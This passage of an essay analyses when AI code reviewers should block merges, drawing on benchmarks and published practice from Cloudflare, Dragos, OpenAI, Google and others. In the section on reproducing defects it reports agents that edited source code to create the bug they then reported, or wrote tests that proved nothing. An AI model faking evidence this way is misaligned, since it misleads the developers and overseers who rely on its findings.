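| Model | Missed defects, verdict first | False rejections, verdict first | Missed defects, reason first | False rejections, reason first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
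| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 3.5% | 19.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 38.6% | 3.5% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% | 53.5% | 14.0% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 8.8% | 19.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 36.0% | 28.9% |

The gain was largest for models that otherwise answer almost immediately. Mahmud also tested the two changes separately on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4. Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 7.9 points on average. The instruction to trace the circuit lowered it by 1.3 points when the verdict still came first, but the two changes together raised it by 13.2. A model that has written "buggy" seldom changes its verdict. In 15 answers, the model gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite conclusion. All 15 verdicts were correct when the reason came first.

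With the reason put first, GPT-4.1 avoided about two-thirds of its false rejections but missed five times as many bugs. If one change in ten is faulty, that means 355 fewer false blocks and 7 more missed defects per 1,000 changes. At the $150 per false block assumed earlier, the avoided blocks save about $53,000, so putting the reason first saves money for GPT-4.1 as long as each extra missed defect costs less than about $7,600. Gemma 4 missed no more bugs than before, so for that model it saves money however much a missed defect costs.

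Mahmud asked each of three models for five answers per module and took the majority. Accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, because all five answers agreed on 93 to 94 percent of modules. Farrag likewise found that most false rejections recur on a second try. Asking the model how sure it is doesn't help much either if the model answers quickly. Gemma 4 reported full confidence on 224 of 228 modules and was wrong on about a fifth.

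The first version of this benchmark included six more modules labelled buggy, but their logic was correct and they failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of all apparent missed bugs. Mahmud also compared real bugs with artificial ones, made by changing a single operator or value, on the same 42 designs. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 artificial ones. Miss rates measured on planted bugs, including the 1 percent in Farrag's study, therefore probably understate how often models miss bugs that arise naturally.

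Error rates on one kind of code are a poor guide to error rates on another. Claude Haiku 5.5 falsely rejected 1.8 percent of the circuit modules and 10.8 percent of Farrag's audited programs, giving its verdict first in both cases. Faulty labels explain some of the difference, but a team that relied on the lower figure for its Python code could see far more correct changes rejected than it expected.

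### Patches and pull requests

A short program contains everything its reviewer needs, but in a repository, the necessary information may be in a file the author didn't change or may be missing altogether.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, studied patches that AI agents had written for real issues in open-source Python projects. GPT-5.4 wrote the 154 attempts in their main set. By the projects' own tests 101 of these were faulty, usually because some required behaviour was missing. In one, Django was supposed to reject anything other than true or false in a certain kind of query. The agent's patch checked for this with

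```python
self.rhs not in (True, False)
```

which looks right. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so 1 still gets through.

The reviewers in Guo and colleagues' study were older or smaller models than the one that wrote the patches. Shown only the patch, they accepted nearly everything. In a small development set, Llama 3.1 8B accepted all nine patches with an omission, and GPT-4.1 caught 27 percent of faults. When the reviewers were also given an organised but unchecked summary of the requirements and of what might be missing, they caught more faults but rejected more good patches too. On 122 further attempts, GPT-4.1 rejected 69 percent of the faulty ones and 62 percent of the acceptable ones. If one patch in ten is faulty, a rejection at those rates raises the probability of a fault only from 10 to 11 percent. GPT-4.1 erred for lack of evidence, since it made no mistakes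 when given the official test results.

Newer systems built for a narrower job do much better. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of pull requests with security holes and controls that contain the complete fix. They tested their own reviewer, PRGuard, which searches the repository for evidence before deciding whether to block. Running on GPT-5.5, PRGuard blocked 43 of 63 vulnerable pull requests and 5 of 50 controls. Running on DeepSeek v4-pro, it blocked 49 vulnerable pull requests and 4 controls. In 37 of the 63 vulnerable pull requests, the diff itself removes a security check. The other 26 are harder, and PRGuard blocked 17 of them with GPT-5.5 and 16 with DeepSeek.

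These error rates are respectable, and the controls are a demanding test because each closely resembles a vulnerable change. But if one pull request in a hundred had a security hole, only about one in eleven of those the DeepSeek version blocked would have one. Blocking could still be worthwhile when a vulnerability would be expensive, as in the earlier $20,000 examples.

A reviewer can also block a faulty change without identifying the fault. Chen and colleagues ran CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, on 31 vulnerable pull requests and counted any serious security finding as a block. It blocked 24 but named the actual vulnerability in only 16. A benchmark that scores only verdicts would have counted all 24 blocks as correct. In one real case, a change let users of one project reach another project's data, and a reviewer blocked it over an unrelated problem with how secrets appeared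 on screen. Fixing that problem would have cleared the block and let the author merge the vulnerability. CodeRabbit did worst when the fault was a missing check, blocking 9 of 14 such changes and correctly explaining 3. When the evidence lay outside the files the author had changed, it named the vulnerability in none of seven cases.

The best systems find about a third of ordinary bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced bugs that open-source Python projects had later fixed back to the pull requests that introduced them. It kept those that a model judged detectable from the code alone and tested nine systems on 174 of them. The two best, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini with an extra step where the model criticises its own review, found 33.0 and 33.7 percent of all the bugs, and 45.8 and 48.8 percent of the high-severity ones. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code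 Assist, found 8.1 percent, although model judges rated 78 percent of its comments as useful. The models are a generation older than some of Farrag's, so newer ones may well score higher. The bugs are also a hard sample, since they had all got past the projects' own review.

Pereira and colleagues conclude that "agents should assist human reviewers, not gate merges", but I don't think their result supports ruling out gating. A reviewer that finds a third of the bugs is dangerous if people treat a lack of comments as approval. But whether its findings should block a change depends on how often they are right, and blocking one bad change in three is useful if the reviewer seldom blocks a good one. The benchmark can't show how often that would happen, because every pull request in it contains a bug and the score for useful comments also counts stylistic suggestions.

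### Why human comments are an incomplete answer key

Many pull-request benchmarks instead score models against the comments that human reviewers left at the time. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on 350 pull requests this way. Given only the diff, the models found 15 to 31 percent of the issues people had raised, and all eight did worse when they also received the surrounding files.

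The human comments are not a full list of defects, so these results don't show that the models missed 69 to 85 percent of defects. People overlook bugs, stop after finding a few, or mention a problem in a chat instead of on the pull request. They also comment on naming and design, where a reviewer can reasonably disagree. A model that found as many bugs as the humans, but different ones, would score badly.

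Scoring an AI reviewer against human comments understates its precision even more. Suppose the AI reports ten problems, six of them real, but the human reviewers mentioned only two of those six. Its measured precision would be 20 percent instead of 60. A team using that figure would make the AI's comments advisory when some of them should block the change.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turns human reviewers' comments into tests. A coding agent revises each change according to the AI reviewer's comments, and the benchmark checks whether the revision passes a test based on the human's comment. This makes scoring more objective, but the AI reviewer still gets no credit for finding valid problems that no human raised.

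Wrong human comments seem to be a much smaller problem than missing ones. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), a study of reviews of the instruction files that guide coding agents, checked 1,987 substantive review comments against the code and documentation and found 25 false ones. Judging whether an AI reviewer's comment is valid can be harder. When three expert developers classified 60 comments for Pereira and colleagues, their pairwise agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.75.

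A team testing a reviewer on its own code will measure missed defects better with bugs it later had to fix than with old review comments. To measure false blocks, it needs a sample of changes that have run without trouble for some time. Somebody also has to check each rejection by hand, since Farrag's experience suggests that some of those changes will turn out to be broken.

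## Checking a finding before it is allowed to block

Many of the comments AI reviewers post are wrong. In *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), experts judged 150 comments by 11 AI reviewers on public pull requests and found a real issue behind 60.7 percent of them. A team can tolerate that many false findings in comments, but a reviewer that blocks changes needs a way to separate real defects from the rest.

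In the full process, agents search for possible defects, read the surrounding code, try to refute each finding, run a test that reproduces the defect, and assign a severity. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a shorter version for pull requests. Most of the evidence on the later steps comes from security teams that scan existing software rather than changes waiting to be merged.

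### Finding candidates and reading the code around them

The first search should be broad, because later steps can discard a false finding but can't recover a defect that the search missed. Dragos, which makes security software for industrial control networks, describes such a search in *Refuted by Default*. Its agents report every plausible flaw and are not allowed to filter their own findings. Repeating the search also helps, since one run found only about half the bugs that several runs did, according to Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026). Duplicate findings need merging before anyone checks them, since Dragos once ran 720 checks on about 40 distinct problems.

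Reading the surrounding code then removes many false findings, such as the warning about an empty list on the weather dashboard. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI tested this effect by having people grade reviews of recent commits to popular open-source projects. Given only the diff, GPT-5 made many valuable comments but raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further and made incorrect or unimportant comments less likely. OpenAI added repository access and code execution together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

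Trębacz and colleagues also varied how long the reviewer could think. They took serious problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, and counted how many GPT-5.1-Codex found again. It found a large share even when it used a small fraction of the tokens spent on writing the code. Extra thinking mostly improved calibration and reduced false alarms. The test set contained only known problems, so it couldn't show whether new findings were right, and the false-alarm result is less certain than the recall result. Short reviews also missed more problems in AI-written code than in human-written code. A team could therefore run a quick search on every change and save longer thinking for findings that might block the change.

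OpenAI tolerates more false alarms from a reviewer that helps to train a code-writing model than from one that developers use. In training, if the reviewer misses a bug, the model may be rewarded for faulty code, and *F* in the earlier formula is close to zero, so even a weak suspicion justifies a rejection. The training reviewer can also see extra information about the task, whereas a deployed one often has to guess what the author intended. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one reviewer for both jobs, partly because a model trained to satisfy an over-sensitive reviewer may start writing overly cautious code.

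### Having another agent try to refute the finding

An agent that has just found a defect will usually defend the finding, so Cloudflare and Dragos both have a separate agent check it. Cloudflare's validator can't report defects of its own, and a second system running on a different model judges the findings the validator accepts. Dragos shows its validator only the file, the line and a guess at the severity, because validators that read the finder's reasoning tended to accept it. The validator must reject any finding it is unsure about. Dragos credits this design with improving its results more than everything else combined.

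In Dragos's largest run, the validators rejected about 79 percent of 2,094 candidates. That figure alone doesn't show whether the rejections were correct, and a rule of rejecting when in doubt will inevitably discard some real defects. Losing them matters less for a gate than for a bug hunt, because a team can still post the doubtful findings as comments.

Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, built a longer version of this process and used it for 31 days on seven targets, including encryption libraries, compilers and the C++ language standard. One agent argues that a defect is real while two others, which see only the claim, try to disprove it. Surviving findings go to a larger panel, then a test, then a critique by a model from another company. The agents rejected about 79 percent of roughly 171 candidates, and the work led to four CVEs (identifiers for publicly catalogued vulnerabilities).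 Agarwal worked alone, changed the process along the way and did not measure how many real defects it rejected, so the results can't show which step helped most.

The test became mandatory after more than 80 agents in an early campaign endorsed a nonexistent vulnerability in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Those agents included all ten dedicated reviewers.

The supposed flaw was a padding oracle, which lets an attacker gradually recover a secret by sending many altered versions of an encrypted message and learning from the program's responses which ones decrypt to correctly formatted data. The agents wrongly reasoned that correct formatting would always make OpenSSL extract the real key and so respond differently. Only the original message yields the real key. An altered message with correct formatting yields a wrong key, which fails a later integrity check, so the result looks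 the same as for incorrect formatting. A fresh agent compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two with wrong keys returned identical values, so an attacker would learn nothing by comparing them.

Ten approvals seem like strong evidence only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Suppose each reviewer endorses a given false finding 20 percent of the time. Ten independent reviewers would all endorse it about once in ten million times. But if one false finding in a hundred rests on a misconception that all ten share, they will all endorse at least one in a hundred, about 100,000 times as often. Agarwal cites research in which two language models gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time when both were wrong, and more capable models did so more often.

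Agents can also agree to drop a real defect. In lcms2, a colour-management library, they unanimously rejected an integer overflow because triggering it seemed to need a 174-megabyte input. Agarwal overruled them, and an agent with a different task found a 4.8-kilobyte input that triggered it. The overflow became one of the four CVEs.

Asking the same model for a tenth opinion therefore adds little. A different model can help somewhat. In one of Agarwal's campaigns, an OpenAI model found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that Claude agents had approved. Over the whole project, though, critique by another company's model removed only about five candidates that had survived the earlier steps. When a finding can be tested, running the test is a better use of money than asking another model.

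### Running a test that reproduces the defect

A test can settle what agents only argue about, but it has to test the right thing. Here are two for the weather dashboard:

```python
def test_mean():
    _mean([])                              # crashes: division by zero

def test_report():
    assert daily_report([]) == "No data"   # passes
```

The first test produces a real crash, but no user can cause it, because only `daily_report` calls `_mean`. The second test takes the same path as real data and shows that the change handles an empty list correctly. A reviewer that accepted the first test as proof would still block a sound change.

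Codex Security, OpenAI's tool for finding vulnerabilities, tests both code fragments and whole programs. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) gives the example of a website that checks a redirect address against a list of permitted ones and then decodes it. An encoded address might pass the check and become a forbidden one when decoded. The tool can extract those few lines and test them with many generated addresses, but OpenAI considers a working attack on the full program the best proof.

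Agents also write tests that don't prove a bug is real. Cloudflare found that some edited the source code so that an attack worked, then reported the bug they had created. Others wrote tests showing only that a function meant to run commands did so. Cloudflare now runs every test on the original code and treats a finding with no working test as fake. Of 20,799 candidates, about 12,057 passed its validation. Dragos requires an attack to succeed three times, each from a clean start.

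In a 2026 security sprint at OpenAI, more than 250 people used the company's latest models to look for vulnerabilities across its systems. OpenAI reports that agents reproduced 19.5 percent of findings in a running system, and that the false-positive rate after this validation was 0.81 percent. OpenAI doesn't define the false-positive rate. If it means the share of reproduced findings that were wrong, then out of 1,000 findings, agents would have reproduced 195, of which one or two were false.

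These figures come from scans of existing systems, not from pull requests. A team can spend days during a sprint building a realistic copy of a service, but an author trying to merge a change will not want to wait that long. Cloudflare's full scans can take hours, so it does not run them on each pull request. Dragos has built a smaller version of its process that examines only a developer's change and the code it affects. It takes a median of about eleven minutes and five dollars per run. Dragos allows it up to one defensible finding on a clean change, which is acceptable for advice but far too many if every finding blocks.

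### When a test fails to reproduce the defect

The other 80.5 percent of OpenAI's findings were not necessarily false. A test may fail because the defect doesn't exist, because the test is poor, or because the test never reached the code. At Dragos, 748 agents used 68.7 million tokens and confirmed nothing because the account they were testing with lacked permission to reach the code. After Dragos fixed the account, the same process confirmed 12 of the same candidates, four of them critical, using 3.7 million tokens. OpenAI likewise had to repair its test environments before it could tell whether a finding had failed to reproduce or its test had been unable to run.

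The more often a test catches real defects, the more its failure to reproduce a finding should lower confidence in that finding. Suppose a finding has a 40 percent chance of being right, and a test would appear to reproduce 2 percent of false findings.

| Result of the test | Chance the finding is right, if the test catches 60% of real defects | Chance the finding is right, if the test catches 95% of real defects |
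|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | 95% | 97% |
| Ran but did not reproduce | 21% | 3% |
| Could not run | 40% | 40% |

Under the costs assumed earlier, blocking a change over a possible $2,000 defect is worthwhile when the probability that the defect is real exceeds 16.7 percent. A block would still be justified if the weaker test failed to reproduce the defect, but not if the stronger test did. For a $20,000 defect, the threshold is 1.9 percent, and a block would be justified even if the stronger test failed to reproduce it.

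A rule that only reproduced defects can block a change ignores these differences and would let several kinds of serious defects through. Some appear only when two requests arrive at almost the same moment, or only with the live system's data and settings. Others can be reproduced only with equipment that the agent doesn't have. Cloudflare lets its agents request missing tools, and they have done so 25,472 times across 128 repositories. One requested a machine running the FreeBSD operating system to confirm an attack.

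Defects that cross service boundaries are also easy to miss. Every test in Codex's repository could pass after the rename to `rawResponseItem/done`, because the rename would break a different program, Codex Cloud. An agent would need to run both together to reproduce the failure. Running code can't confirm some findings, such as a missing permission check when nobody has written down who should have permission.

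The rule suits defects that are easy to reproduce, such as a crash on a particular input. If an agent has the right environment and still can't trigger the crash, that is good evidence against the finding. For a change that might delete customer data or break another service, a written argument that a person can check may be the best evidence available before the merge.

### Assigning a severity

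A gate that blocks changes over serious findings depends on accurate severity labels as well as real findings. If a reviewer labels a minor flaw critical, the gate blocks a change that should only have received a comment.

The best measurement of this comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and about 50 partners use its Mythos Preview model to find vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers, almost all at outside security firms, checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical in open-source software. They judged 90.6 percent to be real, but confirmed only 62.4 percent as high or critical. A gate that blocked changes based on those labels would have been wrong on more than a third of its blocks, and in three-quarters of those cases the flaw was real but less serious than labeled.

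Anthropic's figures for November 2026 are slightly better on the first measure. Reviewers had confirmed 94.2 percent of 6,376 findings as real, across all severities. That count includes bugs already reported by others and bugs that maintainers probably won't fix. The security firm VulnCheck doubted an earlier figure of 91.4 percent because Anthropic's public record listed more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. It also pointed to curl, a widely used data transfer program, where only one of five reported findings was confirmed as a vulnerability. Five findings are too few to refute the overall rate, and fixes take time. But VulnCheck's objection matters for blocking, because a bug that maintainers would never fix is seldom worth blocking a merge for.

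Other teams also found that models rate severity too high. Agarwal's agents lowered the score in eight of nine cases when they had to argue against it. Dragos's scan rated eight of ten multi-step attacks critical, but only two kept that rating after agents tried them on a running system. One depended on a setting the real product doesn't allow. This is a good reason to assign severity last and base it on what the test showed.

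A written standard also helps. OpenAI found that its agents' early severity labels were too broad and changed with the wording of the agents' instructions, so it kept a fixed version of the instructions and compared the labels with those of human reviewers.

These results all concern security flaws in existing code. There is much less evidence for ordinary bugs in pull requests, and the labels on review comments may not form a scale of severity. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) analysed comments that CodeRabbit had sorted into groups such as "Potential issue" and "Nitpick", but declined to treat the groups as levels of severity.

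### Whether confidence and agreement predict correctness

A reviewer is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the findings it calls 90 percent certain, about 90 percent should be real. Suppose a team checks 100 findings and gets these results:

| Stated confidence | Findings | Real defects | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 60% | 50 | 20 | 40% |

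This reviewer is overconfident by 20 points in both groups. For a $500 defect, where the threshold is 50 percent, its stated confidence would justify blocking on all 100 findings, but only those it rated 90 percent are right often enough to block. Its ratings are still useful because the first group is more reliable, and the team can now read "90" as 70 and "60" as 40. A reviewer that rated every finding 55 percent would be perfectly calibrated overall but wouldn't help the team choose which to block. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the first reviewer's pattern in language models generally, with confidence that separated right answers from wrong ones well but was often poorly calibrated.

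Few studies have measured whether AI code reviewers' stated confidence predicts that their findings are right. The closest result in *CodeReviewBench* is for an AI judge that decided whether developers had acted on review comments. Zhang and colleagues compared 111 of its decisions with those of experts. The experts agreed with 84.6 percent of its decisions when its confidence was 0.4 or lower, 81.0 percent between 0.4 and 0.7, and 89.5 percent above 0.7. The sample is small, but differences like these would help very little in deciding which findings should block a change.

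Studies of related tasks mostly find overconfidence. In *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025), models answering questions about software development were right more often when they were more confident, but all of them overestimated their accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that overconfidence was worse on hard tasks, and in code review, hard cases are where a team most needs guidance. Good calibration on a benchmark also may not carry over to real work. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied models' confidence in the security of the models' own code. One method improved calibration on controlled tests, but calibration still got worse in realistic repositories.

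Adams and colleagues describe an AI reviewer at Meta whose confidence must be at least 8 out of 10 before a low-risk change can merge without human review. To find out how reliable a score of 8 is, a team has to record how a fair number of such changes turn out. If 45 of 50 findings at one confidence level prove right, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 80 to 96 percent.

Agreement between repeated runs is a more promising signal. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five configurations of Claude scan ten small JavaScript projects five times each. They compared the results with those of a conventional scanner made by Snyk, their employer. Of the 156 findings that appeared in all five runs, 134 (86 percent) matched the scanner's, compared with 24 of the 163 (15 percent) that appeared less often.

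The real difference is probably smaller. A finding counted as a match if it named the right type of vulnerability, even in the wrong place, but an unmatched finding had to recur on the same line to count as a repeat. The scanner is also an imperfect answer key. In one project, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection, which lets an attacker slip commands into a database query. The scanner did not report it, but Tal and colleagues think it was probably real. In another project, all 25 runs wrongly reported an SQL injection. The function that seemed to query the database only printed the query and returned an empty list.

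## Rules that decide which findings block

Even when a team knows how reliable its AI reviewer is, it has to decide which findings should block a merge. Long before AI reviewers existed, companies had to make the same decision about static analysis tools, which search code for known patterns of mistakes without running it. Google's published rules for these tools are a useful starting point.

### Google's two standards

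Google's early attempts to use FindBugs, a tool that looks for possible bugs in Java code, failed because engineers acted on few of its warnings. From 2006, FindBugs checked Google's code every night and listed its warnings on a dashboard that few engineers visited. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week going through them. They reviewed 3,954 and filed bug reports for 44 percent, but fixed only 16 percent (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, 2018). Many of the bugs were real but not worth fixing. Google then posted the warnings as comments in code review, but stopped in 2011, partly because false alarms had made engineers distrust the tool.

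The team working on Clang, a C++ compiler, had more success. It found that developers ignored compiler warnings, so it turned them into errors that stopped the program from building. Before switching on each error, the team fixed every existing instance of the problem in Google's code. Google later set a stricter standard for checks that break the build than for checks that comment during review.

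| | Checks that break the build | Checks that comment in review |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Easy to understand | Easy for any engineer to understand |
| Fix | Easy, and automatic where possible | May take more thought, but comes with guidance |
| False positives | None | Under 10 percent |
| Subject | Correctness only | Anything that could matter a lot for code quality |

Google counts a finding as an "effective false positive" if developers see it and take no useful action, even if the tool was right. One check warned about misuse of a text-formatting function, and about once a week a developer reported the warning as a mistake. The warning was correct every time but confusingly worded, and the reports stopped when the team rewrote it.

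Sadowski and colleagues say that the first author picked the 10 percent limit "somewhat arbitrarily", though it turned out to suit developers and to match limits at other companies. Google enforces it with two buttons on each finding, "Please fix" and "Not useful". If a tool's "Not useful" clicks exceed 10 percent of its "Please fix" clicks, Google turns the tool off until its author improves it. In January 2018 there were about 250 "Not useful" clicks and more than 5,000 "Please fix" clicks a day, a ratio of about 5 percent. This ratio doesn't count people who ignored a finding without clicking either button.

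The ban on false positives in the build makes sense for Google. A mistaken build error interrupts developers while they are still experimenting, and they can't run their code until they deal with it. Google can also replace a faulty version of an online service fairly easily. In the earlier formula, the disruption to developers raises *F* and the ease of replacement lowers *L*, both of which raise the blocking threshold. A blocked merge is less disruptive than a broken build because the author can keep working on the branch. Google lets teams choose checks that block merges, but the teams that ask for this usually have very specific checks with no false positives.

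### What AI reviewers change

Many AI reviewers would not meet these standards even for commenting. Experts found a real issue behind only 60.7 percent of the comments in *CodeReviewBench*, and OpenAI's engineers change code in response to 52.7 percent of Codex's comments. Google's click ratio is easier to score well on than either of these measures, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but still large.

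AI reviewers are also harder to test in advance. A static check looks for the same pattern every time, so Google can run it over all its code, count the false alarms and fix the existing problems before any developer sees an error from it. An AI reviewer has no fixed list of patterns, so a team that has verified 100 of its findings about database queries has learned little about whether its next finding on date formats will be correct.

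However, an AI reviewer can find defects that no simple pattern describes, such as the renamed notification that would have broken Codex Cloud. Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge that their build criteria exclude many serious problems because no tool can detect them with certainty or fix them automatically. Under the costs assumed earlier, blocking on a possible $20,000 defect is worthwhile if the defect has at least a 1.9 percent chance of being real. A team that insisted on no false positives would give up nearly all of that benefit.

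Google's practice of judging each check separately is easier to apply to AI reviewers. A team can sort a reviewer's findings into kinds, record how each kind turns out, and let only some kinds block a change.

### From finding to decision at Cloudflare

Cloudflare has published the most detailed rules for an AI reviewer that blocks. Each of its specialist agents has instructions on what to report and what to leave out. The security agent reports problems such as injection flaws, ways around a login and passwords left in the code. It leaves out risks that depend on unlikely conditions, and problems in old code that the change doesn't affect. Cloudflare considers these exclusions the most valuable part of the instructions, because without them developers get so many speculative warnings that they learn to ignore them.

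The agents give each finding one of three severities:

- **Critical:** it will cause an outage, or an attacker could exploit it.
- **Warning:** it makes something measurably worse or creates a concrete risk.
- **Suggestion:** it is an improvement worth considering.

The coordinating agent, which runs on a more capable model than the specialists, then merges duplicate findings and reconsiders how severe each one is. It drops nitpicks, speculation and false positives, and reads the source code when a finding is uncertain. The remaining findings determine the decision.

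| Remaining findings | Decision | What happens on GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only trivial suggestions | Approved | The reviewer approves |
| Only suggestions | Approved with comments | The reviewer approves |
| Some warnings, but no risk to production | Approved with comments | The reviewer approves |
| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Minor issues | The reviewer withdraws any earlier approval |
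| Any critical finding, or a risk to production | Significant concerns | The reviewer requests changes and blocks the merge |

In the weather dashboard's case, one agent might report that `_mean` could crash on an empty list, while another warns that the page now recalculates the average whenever somebody opens it, which makes it measurably slower. The coordinator reads `daily_report`, sees that it already handles empty lists, and drops the first finding. That leaves one warning, so the reviewer approves the change and comments on the speed.

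The developer next makes the dashboard fetch its readings from an outside weather service. The review warns that the request has no time limit, that a failed request repeats without a pause, and that the page has nothing to display if the service is down. A change with only one of these warnings would probably be approved. Together they suggest that trouble at the weather service would take the dashboard down too, so the coordinator withdraws its approval. The change can still merge if the repository doesn't require that approval or if a colleague approves it instead.

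Finally, the developer adds a search box whose code inserts the visitor's text directly into a database query. An attacker could use this to read or delete the data, so the finding is critical. It blocks the merge even if the rest of the change is good, unless a person uses the emergency override.

These rules leave a lot to the model's judgment, although Cloudflare calls them strict. They don't set a number of warnings that separates "some warnings" from several that form a pattern, so the coordinator could reasonably approve the second version of the dashboard on one run and withdraw its approval on the next. The rules favor approval, which limits the damage from false alarms.

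A bigger weakness is that the coordinator discards doubtful findings of every severity. It filters only by the chance that a defect is real, when it should accept a lower chance for a defect that would cost more. A finding with a 5 percent chance of being right deserves a block if the defect would cost $20,000 but not if it would cost $500, and the coordinator drops it in both cases. A team that fears expensive outages could tell its coordinator to keep doubtful findings about, say, data loss, and pass them to a person.

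### Small changes get a lighter review

The rules can only act on what the agents find, and Cloudflare runs fewer agents on small changes. A change of up to 10 lines in no more than 20 files gets the coordinator and one general reviewer. A change of up to 100 lines gets a few more agents. Larger changes get all the specialists, as does any change to a file whose path suggests it is security-related, such as one in a folder called `auth`.

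This saves money, since the lightest review costs 20 cents on average and the full one $1.68. But the number of lines changed is a crude measure of risk. Renaming `rawResponseItem/completed` changes a single line and would break another service, yet under Cloudflare's rules it would get the lightest review unless the file's path looked security-related. Cloudflare says that even its full review can't confirm that every program depending on a changed interface has been updated. A team could reduce this risk by adding the files that define such interfaces to the list of files that always get a full review.

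### How many findings were critical

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, Cloudflare's system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests. The company broke the findings down by agent and severity. The two right-hand columns below are calculated from its counts.

| Agent | Findings | Critical | Share critical | Share critical or warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code quality | 74,898 | 6,460 | 8.6% | 48.6% |
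| Documentation | 26,432 | 155 | 0.6% | 36.3% |
| Performance | 14,615 | 65 | 0.4% | 34.9% |
| Security | 11,985 | 484 | 4.0% | 51.5% |
| Engineering standards | 9,654 | 224 | 2.3% | 48.0% |
| Instructions for coding agents | 6,878 | 18 | 0.3% | 39.2% |
| Release | 745 | 19 | 2.6% | 45.6% |
| All agents | 145,207 | 7,425 | 5.1% | 44.7% |

In Cloudflare's data, the code quality agent has more than twice the security agent's proportion of critical findings, although Cloudflare writes that security's is the highest, at 4 percent. Security ranks first only if warnings are counted too. Letting only the security agent block would have left out about 93 percent of Cloudflare's critical findings, most of them from the code quality agent. Some of those probably weren't critical, since models tend to rate severity too high, but Cloudflare doesn't report how often people agreed with the labels.

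Cloudflare also gives a total of 159,103 findings, but its figures for the individual agents add up to only 145,207, and it doesn't explain the difference.

More importantly, the number of critical findings may be higher than the number of blocked changes. The system reviews a merge request again whenever the author pushes a new version, 2.7 times on average, and repeats every unfixed finding to keep its comment thread open. A critical flaw left in place for three reviews may therefore count three times. One merge request can also have several critical findings. Even if each of the 7,425 critical findings had come from a different merge request, they would cover about 15 percent of all merge requests, and the real share could be far lower.

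### Standards that start as advice

Cloudflare has a second set of rules for its written engineering standards, which it calls the Codex (unrelated to OpenAI's coding agent). Any employee with relevant expertise can propose a standard. The proposal goes through several rounds of comments, and then the person responsible for that area of engineering gives final approval. Reimann counts more than 60 standards so far in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*.

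Each standard contains requirements marked SHOULD or MUST. Under the standard for control plane services (the internal systems that manage Cloudflare's network), teams SHOULD use a particular tool to send settings to the network and MUST document the format of their programs' requests and responses. An AI agent extracts these requirements into a list for the reviewer to check.

The reviewer comments on violations of a standard as soon as the standard is approved. Those violations count against a merge only after Cloudflare separately promotes the standard from "approved" to "enforced".

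| Broken requirement | Standard approved | Standard enforced |
|---|---|---|
| SHOULD | Comment | Comment |
| MUST | Comment | Approval withheld or merge blocked, depending on severity |

Reimann says the step is separate because teams need time to get used to a new requirement and because some requirements need more work before the reviewer can enforce them. The step also lets Cloudflare learn how often the reviewer misapplies a rule while a mistake results only in a comment. Every requirement has a permanent identifier, so the company can track its record even when someone rewrites the standard. This gives Cloudflare much of what Google had with static checks, since each requirement is a known, repeatable question that Cloudflare can score.

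Cloudflare promotes a whole standard at once. If the reviewer judges nine of a standard's MUST requirements well but often gets the tenth wrong, all ten become able to block a merge at the same time. Promoting requirements one at a time would avoid this problem, and the identifiers should make that practical.

The reviewer has flagged close to 230,000 violations of the standards, of which almost 16,000, or about 7 percent, were of a MUST requirement in an enforced standard. What happened to those changes is less clear, because Reimann says in one place that the violations led the reviewer to withhold approval and in another that it "blocked 16,000 merges". A colleague can make up for a missing approval but not for a block. If the reviewer counts violations here as it counts other findings, it stopped fewer than 16,000 merge requests, because one request can break several rules and an unfixed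 violation may count again on every run.

Reported violations appear to have grown rapidly. The figures cover about four months and average about 57,000 violations a month, compared with 9,654 findings from the standards agent in the month to 9 April. More standards, wider use of the reviewer and a change in how Cloudflare counts could all explain the difference.

Cloudflare is moving away from AI for requirements that a simple program can verify. Engineers complained about waiting a couple of minutes for the reviewer and then needing another round to fix what it found. The company now provides linters, static tools that check code in milliseconds, for its TypeScript standards, and it is building one for Rust and plans one for Go. In OpenAI's advice to customers, Srikanth similarly recommends leaving formatting and other mechanical checks to ordinary automated tests and saving written rules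 for questions that need judgment. Mechanical checks are the best candidates for blocking because they give the same answer every time and a team can test them fully in advance, as Google did.

### Choosing a severity threshold

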